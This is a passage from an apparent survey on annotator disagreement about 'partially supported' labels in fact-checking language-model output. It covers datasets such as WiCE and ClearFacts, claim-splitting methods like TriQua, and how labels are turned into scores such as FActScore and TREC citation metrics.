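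To test whether one definition of partial support is clearer than another, researchers would need the same people to apply both definitions to the same claims and evidence. For existing studies, the full table of label counts is more useful than any single coefficient because readers can use it to calculate agreement on "partially supported" separately. In the TREC data, treating each label as a yes-or-no choice gives a kappa of only 0.14 for "partial support", compared with 0.47 for "full support" and 0.37 for "no support".

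## Why do annotators disagree about partial support?

"Partially supported" lies between full support and no support, so annotators can disagree with the label in either direction. Sometimes an annotator has misread something, but careful annotators can also disagree because they interpret the wording differently or allow different amounts of inference.

Few studies that explain individual disagreements use the label "partially supported". In most, annotators judge whether the evidence supports the whole statement, so the findings mainly concern the line between full and partial support.

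### How much may an annotator infer?

Song and colleagues had three annotators check 50 claims against Google search results. All three chose the same label for 41 claims, and the researchers examined the other nine. One of the nine was that radioactive waste disposal aims to ensure public health. A search result from US nuclear regulations listed protecting the general population from releases as a safety objective. Two annotators chose "supported" and the third chose "inconclusive". Protecting people from radioactive releases is surely a matter of public health, but the result doesn't use those words, so the annotators had to decide whether to infer the connection.

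Another of the nine claims was that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Each annotator chose a different label. Evidence of the victory and of the reputation wouldn't show that the victory strengthened the reputation, and splitting the claim into those two parts would drop the disputed word, "solidified".

Claims about feelings and causes often require this kind of inference. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied one-sentence claims that a language model wrote about conversations between customers and contact centers. In one conversation, a customer was "concerned" because an insurance card hadn't arrived, and the model's claim mentioned frustration. Some annotators thought the concern could have led to frustration, while others saw only concern.

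In another conversation, a customer was happy with a new plan's coverage, and the model generated the claim that the customer chose the plan for its comprehensive coverage. Some annotators accepted this. Others thought the customer had more likely changed plans because of a move. With a "partially supported" label, the second group could have accepted the choice of plan but not the reason for it.

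Annotators agreed on some claims about feelings. In one exchange about whether a plan covered a certain doctor, the customer responded "That's great news!", and annotators agreed that the customer was satisfied with the plan.

### Ambiguous examples in fact-checking benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, searched for ambiguous and mislabeled examples in 14 benchmarks, including WiCE. They collected 1,749 statements, each with a document and a label for whether the document supports the whole statement. Reading them all would have taken too long, so they narrowed the search:

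1. Four language models checked every statement and explained their verdicts. The researchers kept the 40% of examples in which at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label.
2. Another model judged whether each explanation was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples.
3. Two researchers read each of these examples and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. This took about four minutes per example.

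They found that 117 examples, or 6.7% of the 1,749, had the wrong label, and 159, or 9.1%, were ambiguous. In the remaining 68, the model was wrong. They then sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example | What is debatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The statement is about the photographer Terry Richardson, but the document says only "Richardson". | Whether they are the same person |
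| Linguistic: the wording is vague or has several meanings | 29.6% | The statement says that the betting company Paddy Power apologized for a tweet. Its spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." | Whether that is an apology |
| Knowledge: the reader needs outside information | 20.1% | One must know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are both Manchester United. | Whether annotators know this and may use it |
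| Numerical: the verdict depends on precision | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the statement says "around 198". | Whether rounding is acceptable |
| Other | 2.5% | – | – |

Annotators could easily disagree about partial support in the Paddy Power example. The document supports other parts of the statement, including the score of a football match, so an annotator who sees no apology would call it partially supported. The numerical example is less convincing, because "around 198" plainly covers 197.9. The researchers also mention a better example, in which the document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000.

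These percentages are not error rates for the original benchmarks. Before the search, the researchers used a language model to discard statements too vague to check on their own, which removed about 42% of the examples. They also didn't read examples where all four models agreed with the label. Ambiguous statements probably make up more than 9.1% of ordinary model output.

#### Effect on the ranking of verifiers

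Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples to make ClearFacts, which has 1,590 examples. They put the 159 ambiguous examples in a separate dataset, GrayFacts. The table shows macro-F1 for the top five of nine verifiers, before and after this cleaning. The other four kept the same ranks.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, then 1st |
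| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd, then 5th |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd, then 2nd |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th, then 3rd |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th, then 4th |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking can't be used to judge current verifiers. But it shows that bad labels can change which model ranks higher when scores are close. Before cleaning, fewer than four points separated second place from fifth.

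The cleaning may also have favored general language models over MiniCheck, a specialized verifier. The researchers reread an example only if at least one of four general models disputed its label, so they could not find wrong labels that all four accepted. They left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models could still have benefited.

On GrayFacts, scored with the original labels, o1 got only 9.4 and MiniCheck got 30.9. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. The way examples were selected probably lowered the scores too, since each one is in GrayFacts because a language model disputed its label. Agreement between models is more informative because it doesn't depend on those labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts, whose examples people found debatable.

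### Where does full support begin?

Annotators can agree on what the evidence says and still set different thresholds for full support. In the study of simulated moviegoers, for example, one annotator labeled nearly three times as many traits "supported" as another.

A strict annotator may reject a claim over a small difference in wording. One of Song and colleagues' nine disputed claims listed traits that "can be chosen" for a child, including eye color. According to the search results, parents "could" choose them in theory. Two annotators accepted the claim, but the third objected that the results didn't show that anyone can do this now.

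Seo and colleagues' results also show how much instructions can change a model's threshold for accepting a statement. One prompt asked whether the document "strongly implied" the statement. Another told the model to reject a statement if any information was missing, and included nine worked examples. The published rates imply that GPT-4o accepted 135 of the 159 ambiguous statements (85%) with the first prompt and 98 (62%) with the second. The stricter prompt also raised its score against the ClearFacts labels from 83.3 to 87.3.

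Contradictions need a threshold too. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HOVER*, created claims that require evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. One claim was that "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". The evidence was that the English director Christopher Nolan made *The Dark Knight* in 2010. An annotator who compares the two word by word might choose "refuted", since "English" contradicts "American". But Bale could have made another film that year with an American director, so the right label is "not enough information". (In fact, *The Dark Knight* came out in 2008, and Bale did star in a 2010 film by an American, David O. Russell's *The Fighter*.)

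The evidence contradicts a detail in the claim without refuting the claim. A "partially supported" label could add a third plausible answer. If the evidence also said that Bale starred in Nolan's film, it would support the part of the claim about a 2010 movie.

### Shared topics and careless reading

Evidence can look like support merely because it is about the same subject as the claim. One of Song and colleagues' claims was that Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab intended to create positive behavior change. Most of the search results were about Stanford's Behavior Design Lab, which works on changing behavior for the better. Only one result named the Persuasive Technology Lab, and it didn't include that intention. All three annotators chose "inconclusive" rather than mistaking these results for support. They might have disagreed if they'd had a "partially supported" label, because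 the results confirm that the lab existed, and an annotator could count that as part of the claim.

Other disagreements come from mistakes. One annotator accepted the claim that Luis Guillermo Rivera had written literary criticism because of a search result about a different writer, Guillermo Sucre. The other two noticed that the evidence never mentioned Rivera.

Models make similar mistakes. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o accepted a statement that described a racing executive as his father's "youngest son", although the document didn't say so. Missed details like this accounted for 47.1% of the model errors the researchers found. A verifier that overlooks one unsupported detail will label a partially supported statement as fully supported.

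### Telling errors from ambiguity

Better instructions can remind annotators to compare full names, but can't tell them who an ambiguous name refers to. Song and colleagues' annotators chose three different labels for the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo. Wikipedia mentions a Jessica Barboza from Venezuela, and a Facebook page belongs to one from São Paulo. The claim alone doesn't show which one it refers to, although the text it came from might.

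Having annotators label a claim independently and then discuss it with the evidence in front of them can help show why they disagree. If one of them realizes they missed something, the disagreement came from an error. If each understands the other's reading and neither changes their mind, the claim or the evidence is probably ambiguous. Sometimes they only lacked a rule, for example about rounding. Agreeing on one can make their labels consistent, but another team could reasonably choose a different rule.

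The test can fail because a confident annotator can talk a colleague out of a reasonable reading. Giving the claim to two new annotators is a useful check. If they disagree in the same way, the first pair probably wasn't careless.

In Shin and colleagues' study, 84 claims remained in dispute after discussions of this kind, while annotators agreed on 410. Of the 84, 31 were about feelings and 53 about relations such as cause and effect.

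Seo and colleagues also checked their own disagreements for mistakes. In the first round, the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 examples. According to the paper's appendix, a second look changed 65 of 106 disputed cases, which would mean most were errors. However, the main text uses 65 for a different group of cases, so this figure is uncertain.

A larger dataset suggests that carelessness explains only a small part of disagreement. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned yes-or-no search queries into about 11,000 claims. Annotators decided whether sections of Wikipedia articles supported each claim, refuted it or were neutral. Their kappa was only 0.36, and they confused "supported" with "neutral" about three times as often as with "refuted". Yet the researchers reviewed more than 12,000 pieces of work and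 found that annotators had broken the guidelines in only 3.2%. The overall rate may have been lower, because the researchers reviewed error-prone annotators more often.

Many of these claims were incomplete. For example, "the legal drinking age is 18" doesn't name a country, so a section about the United Kingdom supports it, while one about the United States refutes it. Reading more carefully would not tell annotators which country was meant. For 15% of the claims, some sections were labeled as supporting and others as refuting.

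### What reduces disagreement, and at what cost?

#### Clearer rules

Shin and colleagues' annotators first worked without guidelines, and their kappa was 0.28. The researchers then wrote instructions to break each claim into words and phrases, distinguish concrete words such as "plan" from interpretations such as "frustration", and check the relation between them separately. Kappa rose to 0.58, although some of the gain may have come from practice.

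Agreement reached 0.82 after the annotators discussed their labels and the researchers removed the 84 disputed claims. As with WiCE, removing disputed claims makes the dataset easier than ordinary text. It also raises agreement automatically, so 0.58 is the better measure of how well the guidelines worked.

Jiang and colleagues had less success. They wrote what they call an exhaustive list of rules, with many examples, to separate "refuted" from "not enough information". In a check of 100 claims, a new annotator still agreed with the majority label only 63% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that cases like the one about Christian Bale are mentally demanding even for well-informed annotators. Rules seem most useful when annotators start with no shared definition. Once they have one, each extra rule covers fewer cases and gives them more to remember.

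#### Practice and marked words

Jiang and colleagues also ran at least two rounds of practice and admitted only labelers who scored 80% on a quiz. If a labeler's accuracy on hidden test questions later fell below 82%, others redid all of that person's work. Metropolitansky and Larson gave applicants a trial of 42 claims, hired four of the six who finished it, and gave them detailed feedback twice. Agreement among those four and one of the researchers was still low, with an alpha of only 0.49.

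Neither study had an untrained group for comparison. The best evidence that practice helps comes from Metropolitansky and Larson's earlier work on Claimify, where agreement rose over several practice rounds, but that was on the easier question of whether a sentence contains a factual claim. Practice takes time, and quizzes can exclude people who read ambiguous claims differently from the researchers, which hides the ambiguity without resolving it.

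Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce annotators' mental effort by highlighting the words they had altered to create false claims, but they didn't report whether this improved agreement. Highlighting is also possible only when researchers know which words were changed, and they don't know this for ordinary model output. Asking annotators to mark unsupported words, as WiCE does, works for any text. It takes longer, but it shows whether two annotators who chose different labels object to the same words.

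#### An "uncertain" option

Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators agreed much less on claims that someone had marked as uncertain. The researchers compare this with AmbiFC, the 2024 version of the dataset built from search queries, where alpha was 0.55 when annotators were certain and 0.21 when they weren't.

Individual annotators therefore seem to have some sense of which cases others will dispute. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) similarly found that individual workers labeling entailment could recognize ambiguity, and that ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels.

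An "uncertain" option is easy to add, but it identifies difficult claims without settling them, and there may be many. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, 44% of the claims left at least one of the five annotators uncertain.

#### Merged labels

When Jiang and colleagues merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", the match rate in their 100-claim check rose from 63% to 90%. Some gain was likely, because merging labels can never lower raw agreement. But a gain this large means that 27 of the 37 mismatches were between those two labels.

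Merging "partially supported" with "not supported" loses detail, as any two-label scheme does. It also doesn't resolve disagreements between annotators about whether support is full or partial, which were the main problem with the simulated moviegoers.

#### Keeping every vote

If three of five annotators choose "fully supported" and two choose "partially supported", a majority vote records only "fully supported" and loses the 60–40 split. In 2021, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues used a statistical method to choose one label for each section and dropped the most disputed cases. AmbiFC keeps the disagreement, so researchers can train models to predict the spread of votes instead of a single answer.

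At the 2021 study's median pay of $22 an hour and median time of 23 seconds per paragraph, one annotator's label costs about 14 cents and five cost about 70 cents. The researchers saved money by starting with two annotators per section and adding three more only when someone found supporting or refuting evidence.

A 60–40 split also doesn't show why people disagreed. Two careless annotators can produce the same split as two who have a reasonable alternative reading. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* challenges the common assumption that researchers should represent uncertainty as disagreement between people. Since individuals can recognize ambiguity, an evaluator could instead ask each annotator to list every label a careful reader might choose. For partial support, a cheaper compromise would be to start with two annotators and collect more votes, with reasons, only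 when they disagree or one is uncertain. This would still miss claims that both annotators misread in the same way.

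## Can finer splitting remove partial support?

If annotators disagree so often about "partially supported", an evaluator could try to do without the label. Min and colleagues proposed this in 2023. Their argument has three premises:

1. A statement is partially supported because it contains several pieces of information and the source supports only some of them.
2. An evaluator can split a text into statements that each contain one piece of information.
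3. Whether the source supports a single piece is not open to debate.

If all three hold, every piece is either supported or not, so two labels are enough. Min and colleagues do have a third label, "irrelevant", but only for statements that don't belong in the biography. They also argue that a label for partial support may have a subjective definition and lead to low agreement. Lage and Ostermann repeated this point in 2025 when they rebuilt the method with open models.

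The argument works for most of the Velo Bridge claim. The two-sentence passage supports the statement that Ana Ruiz designed the bridge and doesn't support the statement that she is Spanish, so neither statement needs a label of partial support.

### Does a partial label lower agreement?

Min and colleagues name two studies that used such a label. One is *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which tests ways of detecting hallucinations. Its annotators labeled 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-3 as "accurate", "minor inaccurate" or "major inaccurate". A third of the sentences got the middle label, which meant they were on the right topic but contained some false information. These labels are about truth rather than support from a given passage, but the difficulty is similar. Agreement between two annotators on 201 sentences, measured by kappa, was 0.595, and it rose to 0.748 when the researchers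 merged the two "inaccurate" labels.

The middle label did reduce agreement here, perhaps partly because of how it was defined. "Major inaccurate" was for sentences unrelated to the topic, so a sentence about the right person that got every detail wrong had no obvious label. But the improvement came from merging the labels given to whole sentences, not from splitting the sentences.

The other study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), had annotators check the citations in AI search results. Pairs of annotators agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported a statement, and 82.2% of the time on whether all of a statement's citations together fully supported it. Asking only about full support made almost no difference to agreement, although the two questions also differ in how much evidence the annotator has to read.

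Min and colleagues' annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which system wrote the biographies. These rates include matches by chance, so they can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.595, but the published label shares allow a rough correction. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 71.5% of the pieces were supported, 12.2% were not and 16.3% were irrelevant. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 0.715² + 0.122² + 0.163² = 55% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.73.

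| Biographies by | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 96% | 39% | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 90% | 45% | 0.82 |
| PerplexityAI | 88% | 55% | 0.73 |

These estimates assume that the raw rates cover all three labels and that both annotators used the labels in the published proportions. They are all higher than 0.595, which fits the argument. However, Min and colleagues hired fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, and they chose biographies because biographies contain specific, objective statements. They didn't test the same biographies with a partial label, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from using small units. A partial label also doesn't have to lower agreement. In *Peerify*, the two annotators of peer reviews had a partial label and reached a kappa of about 0.96.

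The remaining disagreements are a problem for the third premise. Min and colleagues found that only 21% were annotators' mistakes, while in about 70% it was debatable whether Wikipedia supported the statement. One such statement was that Chadwick Boseman was a producer. He was known for other work but had produced one music video. Another was that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. Wikipedia's article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented it.

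Each of these statements contains one piece of information, so splitting it further can't settle whether it is supported. Such statements are also uncommon. Annotators agreed on about 91% of labels overall, so roughly 6% of the pieces were debatable in this way. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the share could be higher in other kinds of text, and they say their method doesn't suit nuanced or debatable claims.

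### What was left after splitting

WiCE labels both whole claims and subclaims, so it tests the first two premises most directly. The table shows its development set.

| Label | Whole claims | Subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Partially supported | 54.7% | 18.2% |
| Not supported | 12.3% | 25.9% |

Splitting reduced the share of partially supported statements by two-thirds, so much of the partial support in whole claims came from mixing supported and unsupported pieces. But there are 949 subclaims and only 349 claims, so the number of partially supported statements fell only from about 191 to about 173. An annotator who reads every subclaim has almost as many of them to deal with as before.

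In the partially supported subclaims, annotators marked about a quarter of the words as unsupported, or 3.3 out of 13 on average. (This excludes the subclaims where they disagreed most about which words to mark.) A supporter of two labels could fairly reply that a 13-word statement probably isn't atomic and that Kamoi and colleagues should have split further. Their check of the splits didn't test whether the subclaims were atomic, so some of the 18.2% would probably disappear with finer splitting. WiCE shows that partial support remains after an ordinary split, but not that it would remain however finely the claims were split.

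These shares are also not typical of Wikipedia, because Kamoi and colleagues had filtered out easy claims, a step that alone removed 604 of 1,343 development claims. If all 604 were fully supported and had the usual number of subclaims, the shares would be closer to 30% of claims and 10% of subclaims without this step.

### Where splitting has to stop

Whether a still finer split would work depends on the statement. The next table tries one on five invented statements.

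| Statement | Further split | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Velo Bridge opened after two years of delay. | The Velo Bridge opened. There was a delay of two years. | A delay to some other project could support the second part. |
| The Velo Bridge is one of the largest bridges in Spain. | The Velo Bridge is large. The Velo Bridge is in Spain. | The comparison with other bridges is lost. |
| About 1,000 people came to the opening. | People came to the opening. There were about 1,000 of them. | Nothing is lost, but the second part is as hard to judge as the original if a source counts 1,150. |
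| The Velo Bridge closed because of a flood. | The Velo Bridge closed. There was a flood. | A source could support both parts even if the bridge closed for another reason. |
| The mayor called the Velo Bridge "a costly mistake". | The Velo Bridge was costly. The Velo Bridge was a mistake. | The mayor's opinion becomes two claims about the bridge. |

Real splits fail in the same way. The instructions for WiCE's workers include a sentence saying that Teresa Mosqueda, a Seattle politician, was the only member of a state health exchange who voted against a raise for its chief executive. One of the subclaims split from it was that she was the exchange's only member, which is false.

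A more careful splitter can avoid some of these failures. It could divide the first statement into "the opening was late" and "the delay lasted two years", which keeps the delay connected to the opening. For the flood, it could add a third subclaim, that the flood caused the closure. But this subclaim presupposes both events, so a source that confirms the flood and the closure without connecting them would still support it only partially.

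Under the guidelines for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, annotators label a claim's causal implication instead of its component claims when its parts are "too interconnected to split". They label a claim "not enough evidence" if the evidence leaves some aspect of it neither supported nor refuted.

Vague comparisons and round numbers are harder, because the mismatch between claim and evidence isn't in a part that can be split off. In one case, Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed about the statement that a building was the first in Edmonton with LEED certification, a rating for green buildings. Wikipedia described it as the city's first project to achieve LEED *Gold*. An earlier building could have had a lower rating, so the evidence doesn't quite establish the claim. No word can be split off to leave a fully supported claim that the building was first.

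The second premise is therefore only partly true. An evaluator can keep splitting a claim until another split would change its meaning, but the evidence may still fall slightly short of supporting one of the resulting subclaims. Two labels can handle this if "not supported" means anything less than full support, as in VeriTrail, but a subclaim that is almost fully supported then gets the same label as one that is made up.

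Some partial support comes from the evidence rather than the claim's wording, so splitting the claim wouldn't remove it. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) splits answers into claims but still lets annotators mark a piece of evidence as one that "partially supports" a claim. The verifier's prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* similarly allows "partial" for a passage, while a claim with only partial evidence gets "not enough information". The distinction is useful because one passage may supply only part of the evidence for an atomic claim. For example, "Its designer was the engineer Ana Ruiz" only partially supports the claim that Ruiz designed a particular bridge if the passage leaves out the sentence that names the bridge.

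### Keeping details attached

TriQua, the system by Liu and colleagues, splits a text without cutting these connections. It represents each fact as a core statement and attaches details such as dates, causes and conditions as qualifiers. Their main example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments":

- **Core:** France – has population of – 64.5 million
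- **Qualifier:** time – 2026
- **Qualifier:** excludes – overseas departments

The verifier checks the core and its qualifiers together against the evidence. If the evidence doesn't support the whole fact, the verifier lists the components that failed. Each core and each qualifier counts as one unit in the score, so if only the year is wrong, the sentence gets two out of three. Song and colleagues' VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, so the same error would give it a score of zero.

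In the Velo Bridge claim, the core could be that the bridge opened in 1932, with "after two years of delay" as a qualifier. The score would still be 60%, as with the original five subclaims, but it would be clear to the verifier that the delay must be to the opening. In effect, TriQua allows facts to be partially supported and records which component lacks support, much as WiCE's annotators did by marking words.

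This helps most with causes and dates. For reported statements, the prompt requires the speaker to stay in the core, so that an opinion isn't presented as fact. But one of the prompt's examples, about an aircraft's range, keeps "approximately 7,370 nautical miles" in one piece, and the verifier still has to decide how close the source's figure must be. The scoring rule can also give credit for the details of a false claim. If the source gives a different population for France, the verifier might list only the core as wrong, and the sentence would get two out of three for its details.

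#### How well it works

Liu and colleagues first compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 of ChatGPT's biographies. They then repeated the test with five language models and compared TriQua with VeriScore and RefChecker, which splits text into three-part statements without qualifiers. The table shows the range of average errors across the five models.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
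|---|---|
| TriQua | 7.9–8.5 |
| TriQua, with each fact scored as a whole | 9.2–10.1 |
| VeriScore | 8.7–9.0 |
| RefChecker | 8.5–10.1 |

The second row is the most informative because it uses the same facts and changes only how they are counted. Scoring qualifiers separately reduced the error by 1.0 to 1.8 points. This gain is small, even though the human scores are based on Min and colleagues' atomic facts, which should favor a method that counts small details separately. RefChecker also ranked the biographies slightly more accurately than TriQua with three of the five models.

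The splits seem good. Two language models judged that at least 98% of TriQua's facts followed from the original text, including on a harder set of answers where the figure for RefChecker was 91% to 93%. They found misused qualifiers in 1% to 2% of the facts that had qualifiers. But one of the judges had also done the splitting, and the two agreed only moderately about which qualifiers were misused, with a kappa of about 0.4.

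TriQua did less well on ClearFacts, the cleaned-up benchmark of short claims with supplied evidence. Its overall F1 was higher than VeriScore's and RefChecker's with all five models, but checking each claim without splitting scored 0.3 to 4.1 points higher than TriQua. On claims that connect facts from several articles, VeriScore, which uses ordinary sentences, scored higher than TriQua with every model. Liu and colleagues suggest that sentences preserve links between facts that a structured format can lose.

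TriQua's main weakness on ClearFacts was rejecting supported claims. With one model, it accepted 73% of them, compared with 81% for direct checking. A single failed component was enough to reject the whole claim, which removed the benefit of partial credit.

Liu and colleagues read 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but that both the benchmark and direct checking had labeled as supported. They attributed 20 of the rejections to TriQua's verifier being wrong or too strict, and four to bad splits. In 23 others, they judged that the claim or its label was flawed, for example because the claim was too broad or contained an unsupported modifier. They were judging their own system, but if they are right, some of those 23 claims were only partially supported, and the two-label benchmark had counted them as fully supported.

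## How do the labels become a score?

Once every subclaim has a label, an evaluator has to decide how much each label counts toward the score. The Velo Bridge claim can score 0%, 50%, 60% or 80% against the same two-sentence passage, depending on how large the subclaims are and how much credit partial support gets.

### Factual precision

Min and colleagues define the score of a single response as

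f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I(a), for a in A,

where y is the response, A is the list of its subclaims and |A| is their number. I(a) is 1 if the chosen source supports subclaim a, and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it answered.

This average gives short and long responses equal weight. If a source supports 2 of 2 subclaims in one biography and 10 of 40 in another, the average is 62.5%, although the source supports only 29% of the 42 subclaims.

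The definition makes three assumptions:

1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a subclaim.
2. Every subclaim is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions reasonably well, but not always. The first fails for the claim that Chadwick Boseman was a producer, which is debatable. The second fails whenever a user wants one particular fact. The third fails for Sajid Nadiadwala's awards, because Wikipedia gives conflicting accounts of them.

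Subclaims labeled "irrelevant" also lower the score, because they stay in the total. PerplexityAI had many, partly because it copied search results unrelated to the person. Leaving them out would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%.

### Scoring the Velo Bridge claim

A score that gives credit for partial support needs one more number:

score = (F + w × P) / N

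F is the number of fully supported subclaims, P is the number of partially supported ones, N is the total, and w is the weight of partial support, from 0 to 1. In a two-label scheme that counts anything short of full support as a failure, w is 0.

The usual five subclaims give 3/5, or 60%. But suppose that a splitter stops at two larger subclaims:

1. Ana Ruiz, a Spanish engineer, designed the Velo Bridge.
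2. The Velo Bridge opened in 1932 after two years of delay.

The passage supports only part of each of the two subclaims. If the only labels are "supported" and "unsupported", both subclaims are unsupported and the score is 0/2. If partial support earns half credit, the score is (0 + 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 0.5.

| Units and labels | Full | Partial | None | Score with w = 0 | Score with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
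| Five subclaims, two labels | 3 | 0 | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Five subclaims, marked words | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 80% |
| Two larger subclaims | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| The whole claim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The text and the evidence are the same in every row. Half credit brings the scores for large and small subclaims closer together, but it is a crude estimate of how much of a subclaim is supported. The passage supports two of the three pieces of information in the first large subclaim and one of the two in the second, yet both earn 0.5. A subclaim with nine of its ten pieces supported would also earn 0.5.

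The 80% comes from an annotator who marks only "Spanish" and "after two years of delay" as unsupported, so the two subclaims containing those phrases earn half a point each.

### Combining probabilities for one claim

Kamoi and colleagues' rule for labels would make this claim partially supported. But many verifiers output probabilities instead of labels, and an evaluator needs a formula to combine them. Suppose a verifier gives the five subclaims probabilities of 0.95 (designer), 0.95 (engineer), 0.10 (Spanish), 0.90 (1932) and 0.05 (delay). Their ordinary average is 0.59, which suggests that the claim is more likely supported than not. Two stricter formulas are:

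minimum = min(p₁, …, pₙ)

harmonic mean = n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ)

n is the number of subclaims, and each p is the probability that the evidence supports one of them. The minimum is 0.05 and the harmonic mean is 0.15. If the passage had confirmed that Ruiz is Spanish, raising that subclaim's probability to 0.95, the harmonic mean would rise to 0.21 but the minimum would still be 0.05.

Both formulas suit an evaluator who wants to know whether the evidence supports the whole claim, but they don't estimate how much of the claim has support. They also tend to penalize fine splitting, since each extra subclaim adds a chance of error.

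### How much is partial support worth?

At TREC 2024, full support was worth 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Thakur and colleagues combined these weights in two ways:

weighted precision = total weight / number of judged citations

weighted recall = total weight / number of sentences

For example, an answer might have three sentences. The citation in the first partially supports it, the citation in the second fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is then (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5.

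The judges checked only the first citation in each sentence, so precision and recall differ only if some sentences have no citation. One submission had a precision of 0.698 but a recall of 0.445, which implies that roughly a third of its sentences had no citation. "Recall" here measures how much of the answer has support, not whether the answer left anything out.

The weight of 0.5 puts partial support halfway between the other two labels. The table shows how the average for the 6,742 from-scratch judgments changes with that weight. Human judges chose "full support" 2,752 times and "partial support" 1,652 times, while GPT-4o chose them 3,110 and 2,421 times. The averages were calculated for this reference from those counts.

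| Weight of partial support | Human judges | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.408 | 0.461 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.641 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.820 | 0.167 |

The difference between the judges triples, although no label changes. GPT-4o chose "partial support" more often, so its average rises faster with the weight.

The weight given to partial support can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system has full support for 50% of its sentences and no support for the rest, while another has full support for 40% and partial support for another 40%. The second system scores higher if partial support is worth more than 0.25, and lower if it is worth less.

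In TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues kept half credit for partial support when they scored citations, but gave none when they measured completeness. To measure completeness, they listed the pieces of information that a good answer needs, marked some as vital, and calculated the share of vital ones that the answer fully supported. In their example about the effects of sports on society, an answer fully supports one of three vital pieces and partially supports the other two. It scores 1/3 under their rule, but would score 2/3 with half credit for partial support.

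### Citations that support a statement together

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* counts a partially supporting citation either in full or not at all:

citation precision = (T_full + T_partial) / N

N is the number of citations, and T_full is the number that fully support their statements. T_partial includes a partially supporting citation only if the statement's citations together fully support the statement and none does so alone.

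Suppose an answer states that Ana Ruiz designed the Velo Bridge, which opened in 1932, and cites one page for the designer and another for the year. Each page supports only part of the sentence, but together they support all of it, so citation precision is 2/2. TREC's method would use only the first page and give a score of 0.5. If the second page didn't mention the year, neither citation would count and precision would be 0. Citation recall is the share of statements whose citations together fully support them, with no partial credit.

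The study tested four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements (recall), and 74.5% of citations counted as supporting. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. These figures are too old to be used to judge current products.

Bing Chat had the highest citation precision, at 89.5%, but annotators rated its answers the least helpful of the four systems. It often copied closely from the pages it cited, even when they didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. An answer can therefore score high for support and still be of little use.

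### Refusals and short answers

A model can also raise its FActScore by refusing difficult prompts, since the score excludes refusals. The next table compares the published scores with what they would be if each refusal scored zero.

| System | Refused | FActScore | With refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% |

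Counting refusals as zero cuts ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from about 16 points to 8. But zero is too harsh, because declining to write about an unfamiliar person is better than inventing a biography.

Short answers have a similar advantage. Min and colleagues found that statements later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, so a model could improve its score by stopping early. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of subclaims alongside the score. For example, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 subclaims and Vicuna's averaged 46. On average, Vicuna's biographies therefore had about 18 supported and 27 unsupported subclaims, compared with 7 and 10 for Alpaca's.

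Another remedy is a score that rewards a sufficient number of supported facts. Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K with SAFE in 2024, and Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, define it as follows:

P = S / |A|

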